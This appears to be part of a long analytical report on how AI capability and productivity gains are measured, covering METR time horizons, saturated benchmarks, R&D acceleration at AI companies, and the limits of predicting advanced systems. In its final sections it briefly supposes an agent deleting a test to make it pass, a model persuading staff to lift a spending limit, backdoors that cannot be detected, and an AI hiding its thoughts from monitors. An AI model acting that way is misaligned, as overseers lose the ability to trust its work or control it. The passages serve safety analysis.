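METR can measure a long horizon only if the test has enough long tasks that the model fails. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, only 31 of which take a person 8 hours or more. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks of that length, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

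If a model passed every task, the fit would keep improving as *h* increased, so the test would show that the horizon was long but set no upper limit on it. When a model fails only a few tasks, the upper limit depends on those few.

METR calculates its error ranges by resampling. It draws task families at random, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same for the tasks within each family and the attempts at each task, then refits the curve. After many repeats, it reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Suppose there are 80 families and all of a model's failures are in three of them. About 5% of the resamples will leave out all three and so contain no failures, which makes their estimates infinite. A 95% range leaves out only the top 2.5% of results, so its upper end would also be infinite.

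Opus 4.6 had not quite reached that point. Cotra reports an estimate of about 12 hours with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the upper end was five and a half times the estimate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a weaker model that fails many of the tasks, the estimate was 60 minutes and the range was 32 to 106 minutes, less than a factor of two in either direction. More long tasks would narrow the range. When METR increased the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

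Because so few tasks are informative, a handful can change the result. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and a METR note on its modelling assumptions reports that excluding them changed the horizon by 5 to 10% for most models but cut Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. A few machine-learning optimisation tasks accounted for almost all of the difference, including one that Opus 4.6 always completed and Opus 4.5 never had.

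Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on the public tasks. METR thinks the scores are probably genuine because the model also did very well on other optimisation tasks. Even so, nearly five hours of the estimate came from a few tasks.

In April, Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. On May 8, METR added its warning about readings above 16 hours, along with its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

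### How much the analysis matters

Near the edge of the test, METR's choice of curve also has a large effect. Strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and under a steep logistic curve, such failures are almost impossible. The fitted curve is therefore flatter and reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR tested this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its results. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. Across the other reasonable methods that METR tried, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.

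The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of staff estimates are within a factor of four. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. The longest times are also more likely to be too high, because an overestimate can place a task among the longest. One method of correcting for this lowers the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

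Another possible error would make the horizons too short. When METR estimates how long a task takes people, it leaves out those who tried and failed. If someone works for ten hours without finishing, the task probably takes more than ten hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included failed attempts and found that horizons rose by 28 to 47%. METR left them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. A 30% cut and a 40% rise would roughly cancel, but both figures are too uncertain to rely on that.

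The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the horizons are wrong by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same. It would be wrong if the error grew with task length, for example because METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

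Changing the tasks affects the trend. For models released since 2023, METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days with its older suite and 131 days with its January 2026 suite. The newer suite lowered METR's estimates for early versions of GPT-4 and raised them for GPT-5. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

Multiplying human time by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty either, which fits Lewis's argument that benchmark scores don't determine the distances between models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Increasing a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it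 from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases are tenfold. METR's January estimates put GPT-4's time horizon at under 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at an hour, so part of the growth between them may have been easier to achieve, but that wouldn't explain fast growth since then.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

In November 2026 METR published results from a new set of tasks, many of them much longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month doubling time METR first reported. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people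 it tested.

Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. In March, after the Opus 4.6 result, she guessed that it would be over 100 hours if anyone could measure it. The 27-hour result is much closer to her first forecast, but it comes from different tasks. Models may have improved less than she came to expect, or the new tasks may be harder for AI than the old ones of the same length.

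METR also added tasks that need judgment and that a program can't grade. In one, models had to design new tests of AI that METR could use in its research. METR's staff scored the designs and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

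A count of useful designs would show no progress, because it was zero. All-or-nothing marks for arithmetic have the same problem. METR's grades do show some progress. A year earlier, models' designs had been "clearly below the bar", while those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar". But a few verbal grades from a few tasks are not enough to calculate a doubling time.

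Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that METR had only a few judgment tasks and that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that judgment tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The people who mark them may disagree, and they take longer than a program would.

Models may also be improving more slowly at tasks that are hard to check. Epoch AI warns that the accelerations it measured may not extend to these tasks, because subjects where a program can mark the answers are natural targets for reinforcement learning. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

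Evaluators have begun to rely on other evidence. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks. It based this judgement mainly on one optimisation task, a questionnaire completed by Anthropic and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. Staff who use a model every day may know things about it that tests miss, but outsiders can't repeat an interview as they can a test.

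### Benchmarks with short lives

Many other tests have reached *saturation*, meaning scores are so near the top that the test no longer separates models or shows an upper limit on what they might be able to do. Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, with older ones more likely to be. Benchmarks written by experts lasted longer than those written by crowds of online workers. Keeping the test questions private gave no clear protection, so leaked answers don't seem to be the main reason benchmarks saturate.

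FrontierMath shows how quickly models can outgrow even a very hard test. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, its hardest level, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the research-level mathematics problems. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and had solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

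Tier 4 went from nearly impossible to nearly solved in 14 months. It could separate the best models only in the middle of that period, because nearly all of them failed at the start and nearly all passed by the end. The final scores still set a high lower bound on the best models' mathematical ability.

### What a harder test costs

When models outgrow a test, people have to write harder tasks, and measuring a time horizon also requires timing other people on them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), by a METR researcher, estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' work and cost more than a million dollars. That doesn't include writing the tasks, or the time of people who try one and fail. GPQA, the graduate-level science test, cost about a hundred thousand dollars in total, which many academics found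 shocking in 2024.

As models' time horizons grow, the tasks needed to test them take people longer to complete. Fifty 64-hour tasks would take 6,400 hours to time. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, adding these tasks would keep the test useful for only about 3.6 months longer. Over a year, the human time needed for a fresh set of 50 tasks would grow about tenfold. METR can save money by estimating task lengths, as it mostly did in November, but estimates are less accurate than timings.

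Long tasks also take a long time to prepare, so models may outgrow a test before its designers finish it. METR released its 228-task suite on January 29, 2026, and warned about readings above 16 hours 99 days later. That interval is slightly shorter than the doubling time METR now reports.

### Tidy tasks

Critics object that METR's tasks are too neat. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that automatically marked tests favour clear-cut problems over messy ones, and cites companies' data on their internal tasks, which show much shorter time horizons.

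METR concedes much of this, describing its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work, which often involves other people and has no exact measure of success. The models it tested did worse on the messier tasks in the original study, and results dropped substantially in later work when METR judged the quality of the whole solution rather than relying on automatic tests alone. METR says it made the tasks self-contained to be fair to both humans and AI. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer, since someone who already knew the project would be quicker.

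A METR post on the original study's limitations, written by one of its main authors, gives another reason why the problem is hard to fix. Developers can train models on any task that a program can grade, so tests graded by a program will tend to overstate how well models do real work, unless METR can make its tasks more realistic than the ones companies train on.

According to the same post, horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. They are similar in mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. The post puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes. A 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks is good evidence that a model can solve long, well-defined technical problems, but much weaker evidence that it can run a project with colleagues.

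### A pass rate of one half

Few people would give work to someone who fails half the time. The METR author agrees that some jobs need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating, especially when mistakes are damaging and hard to spot.

METR replies that it can't measure such high success rates with its current tasks. The author estimates that a 99% horizon would need about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths. A model that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks in a row, so even a perfect score would only just show that a model's failure rate was below 1%. The tasks would also have to be nearly faultless. If 2% of them were broken, no model could pass more than 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

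METR also argues that because 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, horizons at higher success rates probably have too. The author's post weakens that argument. METR's curve has only two parameters, so the 80% horizon is partly a consequence of the 50% one. If a model gets better at very hard tasks, its curve becomes flatter, and its 80% horizon can even fall. With a larger set of tasks, METR could estimate the two horizons separately and check whether they grow at similar rates.

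The author stands by the trend more than by any single figure, and says the most important results were the slope and a forecast based on it. The forecast was that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. If horizons kept growing from 27 hours at the rate METR reported in November, they would reach 167 hours in the autumn of 2027. But this assumes the trend will hold for tasks six times as long as any horizon METR has measured.

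### Whether length still measures difficulty

Human time may be a poor measure of difficulty for very long tasks. A person needs 50 minutes to do a hundred sums that take 30 seconds each, but doing them doesn't require a 50-minute time horizon. METR excludes tasks that anyone could split into independent parts like this. Cotra doubts that many month-long software tasks are fundamentally different from the excluded ones. Several people can build separate parts of an online shop at the same time, whereas a one-hour debugging job usually depends on one person keeping every step in mind.

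If all long projects could be split up, a model that reliably completed 80-hour tasks could complete projects of any length by giving the parts to copies of itself, so its horizon would have no meaningful upper limit. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting up a six-month project well might take two months. She describes a colleague's proposal to measure difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, which would give less weight to work that people can divide among themselves.

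Some projects already seem to be beyond what METR can measure. Cotra mentions a web browser and a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. AI agents wrote imperfect versions of both, which she estimates would take a person weeks or months. Because the specifications were unusually precise, she thinks models already had horizons of over 100 hours on that kind of work when METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours.

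### A test that has run out

When a benchmark saturates, it can no longer measure the capability, but new tasks may still be able to. METR's January suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Six months after METR reported this limit, its new tasks gave an estimate of 27 hours.

Testers can also use problems that nobody has solved. FrontierMath has a separate set of open problems, and the First Proof project gives AI systems questions from current mathematical research. Each problem is useful only for a while, because its solution may end up in later models' training data, but testing several models on it at the same time still gives a fair comparison. Judgment tasks are still useful too, since people do better than models on some of them. These tasks need more human markers and examples.

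The METR researcher who wrote about running out of benchmarks expects that by mid-2027, no test made in 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in the best models. A company might then have to decide on a release before anyone had finished a harder test. Anthropic had to make such a decision for Opus 4.6, which got top scores on the tests the company had used to show that earlier models were below a capability threshold. Anthropic asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and they said no.

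## Measurements of AI at work and the difficulty of sizing the gains

People who use a model every day may notice abilities that no test covers, but they can badly misjudge how much time it saves them. METR showed this with a randomised trial in the first half of 2025, which Becker, Rush and colleagues reported that July. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. For each task, a random draw decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

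The developers took 19% longer to finish the jobs with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. A job that takes 100 minutes without AI would have taken them 119 minutes with it, but they would have believed it took 80.

Because AI was assigned to tasks at random, the slowdown can't have come from developers saving AI for the hardest ones. But the developers used early-2025 tools and already knew their code so well that an assistant could tell them little, so the result is weak evidence about newer models or about people starting on unfamiliar projects.

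### Why the trial became hard to repeat

In February 2026, METR published an update on its follow-up study. According to METR, the new data suggest that more recent models do speed developers up materially, but the study's design no longer gives a reliable figure for the speedup. Some developers declined to take part, or withheld particular tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work.

If AI halves the time for 30% of equally long jobs and makes no difference to the rest, the true saving is 15%. But if developers withhold every job that AI speeds up, the trial will find no saving. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the estimate from its raw data.

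Many developers also run several AI agents at once now, so the time each job takes is a poor guide to how much they get done. A developer might give three agents one job each, all of which would take an hour by hand, and have all three finished two hours later. A trial that timed each job would record a slowdown, because each took twice as long as it would have by hand, even though the developer got three hours' work done in two.

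Asking people directly avoids both problems, though the 2025 trial is a reason to distrust their answers. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of the work was 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected this difference, since people who can make a chart in a minute will make some that wouldn't have been worth an hour. Respondents also estimated that the gain in value was 1.3 times in March 2025, around the time that a different group of people, in METR's trial, were working more slowly with AI.

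### Twice the earlier pace at Anthropic

If AI makes AI researchers more productive, their company's new models should improve faster than before. METR looked for this effect at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It reviewed performance data on released and unreleased models, reviewed figures on computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic could refuse requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

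The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives METR's estimate that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those that changed the assumption about task difficulty fitted the data about equally well.

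The estimate also depends on the earlier pace. Anthropic's models had improved relatively slowly before late 2025, which makes any later speedup look larger. A pace of 19 points a year is 1.9 times an earlier pace of 10 points, but only 1.4 times an earlier pace of 13.6. Lorica reports that METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies.

Brinsa reports that most of the METR team judged that, overall, Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The team members who made this estimate would not have been surprised if the models were improving 1.3 or 3 times as fast. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) omits the restriction to well-specified tasks and describes Anthropic as developing its AI systems twice as quickly as last year.

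Attributing the speed-up to AI is harder still, because there is no comparable version of Anthropic working without AI. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. It put AI's share of the current acceleration at about 80%, which it called a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace would have risen by about 20% without AI's help. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks causes other than AI mattered a good deal in late 2025.

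The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company reaches it when capabilities improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. An estimate of 1.9 can't confirm this or rule it out, because its interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's comparison period may also have been a slow one, whereas the policy refers to the fastest earlier pace.

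### What outsiders can't check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and mark where a redaction mattered, but readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

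Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published index. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) That may be right, since METR had all the evidence when it formed its view. But METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

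Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could argue that the company made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace. The scores of its unreleased models make a lasting change in pace more likely. In the public version of a document released in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, METR used figures in the private version to calculate a value of 1.97 for one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

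### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work by mid-August. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported spending of up to $23,000 a day. These figures measure what goes into research, so an agent that runs for eight hours and produces nothing useful still counts as a full day.

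Success rates come closer to measuring capability. OpenAI published a second report under the same main title on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the report's estimates of how often agents finished research tasks without human help. The last two rows of the table are rough calculations made by fitting METR's time-horizon curve to the two success rates for each month, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

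| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2–4 human hours finished unaided | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4–8 human hours finished unaided | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The average success rate is therefore a poor guide to how well agents do either kind of work.

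Google has released similar data in the model card, or technical description, of Gemini 4 Argon. Naam uses both companies' figures to argue that benchmarks hugely overstate what AI can do at work. He estimates that on 1 September the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time if their benchmark results carried over to work. That is 133 times his figure for OpenAI, about 12 minutes, and 177 times his figure for Google, about 9 minutes. When he uses matching models for the benchmark and workplace figures, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

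### Do work and benchmarks measure the same thing?

Naam's figure of 26.7 hours was converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR's own measurements imply a much shorter horizon. Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours in November, but at 50% success. On METR's curve, that corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 2.7 hours if the slope is 0.6, or 6.8 hours if it is 1. The November tasks may be harder than those behind Naam's conversion, so this doesn't prove him wrong, but a large part of his widest gap comes from the extrapolation.

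The choice of an 80% success rate matters too. At 50%, the calculation from OpenAI's success rates gives a horizon of 2.2 hours, about a twelfth of METR's 27. Naam argues that the horizon inside OpenAI has grown far more slowly than forecast, and at 80% it has barely moved since March. At 50%, it doubled about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's tasks. Each curve is based on only two success rates, so the 80% figures are long extrapolations, though October's 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. Which figure to use depends on the purpose, and someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs the higher success rate.

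A twelvefold gap at 50% is still large, and some of it surely reflects real weakness, since models did worse on messy tasks in METR's own studies. But the two sides define success and length differently.

METR gives a model complete instructions and lets it work until it finishes or fails, whereas a researcher at OpenAI can type a vague request and correct the result. OpenAI found that over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks in the six months to July involved at least one human intervention. A count of unaided successes excludes all of these tasks, including any that the agent might have finished alone if the researcher had waited. OpenAI's definition of an automated "research intern" also allows for human direction, which is why it could announce in September that it had built one, able to do some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days.

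METR and OpenAI also measure task length differently. METR's figures are meant to reflect the time a capable person who is new to the project would need, while OpenAI's are estimates of how long a human would take. If OpenAI's estimates assume a colleague who already knows the code, a task that METR would count as eight hours might count as two.

Naam also discusses the objection that some requests at work are impossible. If one request in ten could never succeed, the October figures would imply an 80% horizon of 26 minutes on the remaining tasks, instead of 16. Horizon estimates at high success rates are especially sensitive to impossible requests, just as a few broken tasks would ruin a measurement of 99% reliability.

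So Naam is right that a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do three days of a colleague's work on its own. But his ratios don't measure how much benchmarks overstate the models' ability, because they combine the models' weakness at real work with differences in method. Separating the two would require taking a sample of real requests from inside a company, writing them up as self-contained tasks, timing people on them, and running the same model on both the original requests and the rewritten tasks.

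### When the work itself changes

People give an agent harder jobs as it improves, so its success rate can fall while its ability rises. Suppose researchers first give an agent 90 easy jobs and 10 hard ones, and it finishes 80% of the easy jobs and 20% of the hard ones, for an overall success rate of 74%. A later model finishes 90% of easy jobs and 40% of hard ones, but researchers now give it 50 of each, so its overall rate is 65%. Sorting tasks by length, as OpenAI does, removes some of this effect, but two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

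AI can also take over work that nobody was counting. OpenAI's researchers are posting fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one team stopped holding drop-in sessions because so few people came. OpenAI thinks agents now answer many of these questions. A count of finished research tasks would not include the time this saves for the people who used to answer them.

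People can also do more work when each task takes less time. One researcher told METR that people at Anthropic used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more. The extra experiments have some value, but probably less on average than the ones people already thought were worth the setup time.

Counts of code are open to the same doubt. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that the increase implies researchers were more than twice as productive, assuming each line was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with the modelling.

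### Gains that get stuck elsewhere

Even an accurate measure of faster coding would not show how much faster research goes, because coding is only one part of it. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest alone, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If researchers spend half their time on work that AI makes 12 times faster, the total speed-up is 1.85 times. If a better model makes that half 24 times faster, the total rises only to 1.92. A large improvement in the model's ability at that work therefore barely changes the overall pace. This calculation assumes a fixed mix of work, so it understates the gain if people shift towards work that AI has made faster.

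This helps explain how employees can feel much faster than their company becomes. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them work about 12 times faster, Brinsa reports, while METR's estimate for the improvement in models was about twofold. METR gave the polls little weight because people had answered with little thought. But the figures could differ even if the employees were right, since a researcher who writes an experiment in an afternoon may still wait days for the computers to run it.

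The same multiple can also mean very different things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Read strictly, the claim means that Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. By the formula above, a fourfold gain would require AI to reduce the time spent on three-quarters of their work to zero. The paper's author thought a gain that large, in this strict sense, was very unlikely.

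OpenAI expects the tasks that AI does worst to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. Computing power is another limit, and growth in it can make AI's contribution look larger than it is. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal, so AI can't account for all of the increase.

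### Metrics that would help

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and with what effects. They argue that no single metric is enough, because each has weaknesses that others can make up for.

Records of how researchers spend their time look the most useful for sizing the gains. If coding falls from half the week to a tenth while checking results grows from a tenth to half, AI has taken over the coding and checking has become the bottleneck. Neither a benchmark nor a count of code would show this. Keeping these records takes some effort, and Chan and colleagues suggest that outside groups build time-tracking software to help. OpenAI's November report already has a section on how its researchers spend their time.

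Data on headcount and on how computing power is divided between uses are easier to collect, and they help explain what caused the gains. If a company's models improve twice as fast while its staff also doubles, AI deserves less of the credit. Chan and colleagues also propose tracking how the research budget is split between people and capital, such as computers. A rising share for capital could mean that AI is replacing labour, but it could also mean that the company has bought more chips to train larger models.

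Staff surveys, which Chan and colleagues include, are easy to run but look like the weakest way to measure a speed-up. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it concluded that a survey of staff who used the model provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse questions, and noted that people generally struggle to answer such questions accurately. Surveys may still be useful for comparing groups. If safety researchers report a much smaller gain than colleagues who build new capabilities, errors common to both groups would partly cancel out.

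Randomised trials are still the best way to establish causation, though Chan and colleagues warn that they take much more effort. A trial could compare a new model with the previous one, since developers might accept using the older model more readily than working without AI. It would have to count everything a person finished in a week, so that running several agents at once did not look like a slowdown. It would measure only the gain from one model to the next and would miss any bottleneck outside the person's own work.

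Chan and colleagues also recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. This would suit figures that companies consider commercially sensitive, such as how they divide their computing power. Officials could then check some of what Anthropic redacts, and other companies would learn little from an industry total.

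## Anticipating behaviour when scores no longer bound capability

A developer who knows how capable a model is may still not know what it will do. In chess, for example, an observer can be almost certain that a much stronger player will win but be unable to predict that player's next move.

### Sure of the result, unsure of the moves

The entry *Vingean uncertainty* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, names this state after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. When Vinge tried to write about a character with superhuman intelligence, the editor John Campbell sent him a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

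Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not always have predicted its moves. They did know that it would play to win, and the stronger they made it, the more confident they could be that it would succeed.

In a thought experiment from Arbital, an observer estimates before each move the probability that Deep Blue will play each legal option, and an imaginary player called RandomBlue picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The observer's forecast for any single move is the same for both players, but the observer should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. An unlikely move is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the move probably has an advantage that the observer missed. The probabilities therefore leave out the observer's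 knowledge that Deep Blue chooses its moves to win.

Predicting a benchmark score is like predicting who will win a chess game. That is usually enough in chess, because any legal way of winning is acceptable, but at work the method also matters. For example, a programming agent can make a failing test pass by fixing the program or by deleting the test, and we can predict that the test will pass without knowing which the agent will do.

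Deep Blue's programmers also knew its goal, because they had written it into the program. Developers know much less about what a language model will pursue in an unfamiliar situation, as emergent misalignment shows. But the uncertainty can disappear in a very simple, closed game such as noughts and crosses. People already know how to play it perfectly, so no machine can surprise them with a better strategy.

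### A proof about exact prediction

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the actions of a system smarter than any human, even if they know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict such a system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system, but the system is by definition smarter than any person.

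The proof shows only that a predictor must make at least one mistake, so it is compatible with someone correctly predicting 999,999 decisions out of a million. It also applies only to people working without help. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits its version of the claim to prediction "without machine aid", and anyone with an exact copy of Deep Blue could find its next move by running the copy. Testers do roughly this when they try out a model before release, although users may later give it very different inputs.

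People can also prove things about actions they can't predict. A chess program that correctly checks each move against the rules before playing it will never make an illegal move, even if no one can predict which legal move it will play. A payment system that rejects transfers above $100 limits the loss from any single transfer, whatever a model tries to send. Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no single method can decide for every possible program whether it will behave in a given way, but the theorem doesn't rule out proving a property of one particular program.

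Yampolskiy grants that statistical prediction can do better than chance, and points out that people often predict the outcome of a physical process without following each atom. He concludes that AI can be made safer, although "100% safe AI" is impossible.

A better argument for Yampolskiy's position than the proof is that a bound holds only against the ways around it that its designers thought of. The $100 limit fails if a model persuades an employee to raise it. The paper discusses systems that know facts people don't and can use them in strategies that people would not recognise as likely to succeed. It quotes the argument that people in the tenth century could not have contained the twentieth century, although the people in both were the same kind of human. It also quotes the counter-argument that people understand some domains very well. For example, no system, however intelligent, will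 turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions. Bounds therefore deserve most trust where well-understood laws or simple code leave few ways around them, and least where a system deals with people, whose weaknesses nobody fully understands.

### Capabilities that nobody tested for

*On monitorability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2024) argues that nobody can reliably foresee some of an advanced system's capabilities. Under its formal definition, a perfect monitor must predict, for any input, which combination of advanced capabilities the system might show. Twenty capabilities form more than a million combinations, so this is a very high standard. A monitor that gave early warning of 18 of the 20 would not meet it but would still be very useful.

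Part of Yampolskiy's argument is that emergent properties cannot be detected beforehand "by definition", but Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used weaker models to predict how well stronger ones would do on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. Yampolskiy also considers the objection that smaller models already had the beginnings of these abilities, and replies that it does not hold for capabilities nobody explicitly tests for. That is true, but it shows only that nobody measured those capabilities, and a test might have found them.

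Yampolskiy could answer that this doesn't help a developer much. Even if some test would reveal each capability, the developer needs tests that cover all of them, and nobody can write those without a complete list of what a model might do. The paper adds that thorough testing may take much longer than training. A developer could then miss an easily tested capability because there were too many others to check.

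The paper also cites a result that comes close to showing that an ability could not have been measured in advance. Goldwasser and colleagues studied backdoors in classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. Someone with the secret key to a backdoored classifier can change its answer to any input by altering the input slightly. In the stronger form of the result, nobody without the key can feasibly tell the backdoored program from a normal one, even by reading all its code. This seriously limits what inspection can detect, but the result concerns deliberate sabotage and does not show that ordinary training produces abilities that are equally well hidden.

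One partial remedy the paper suggests is to keep a full log of a system's thoughts and actions. It quotes Turchin's argument that an AI cannot hide its thoughts before it decides to hide them, so a monitor might catch that decision. This works only if the monitor can read the thoughts, and Turchin notes that most current neural networks are opaque.

### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

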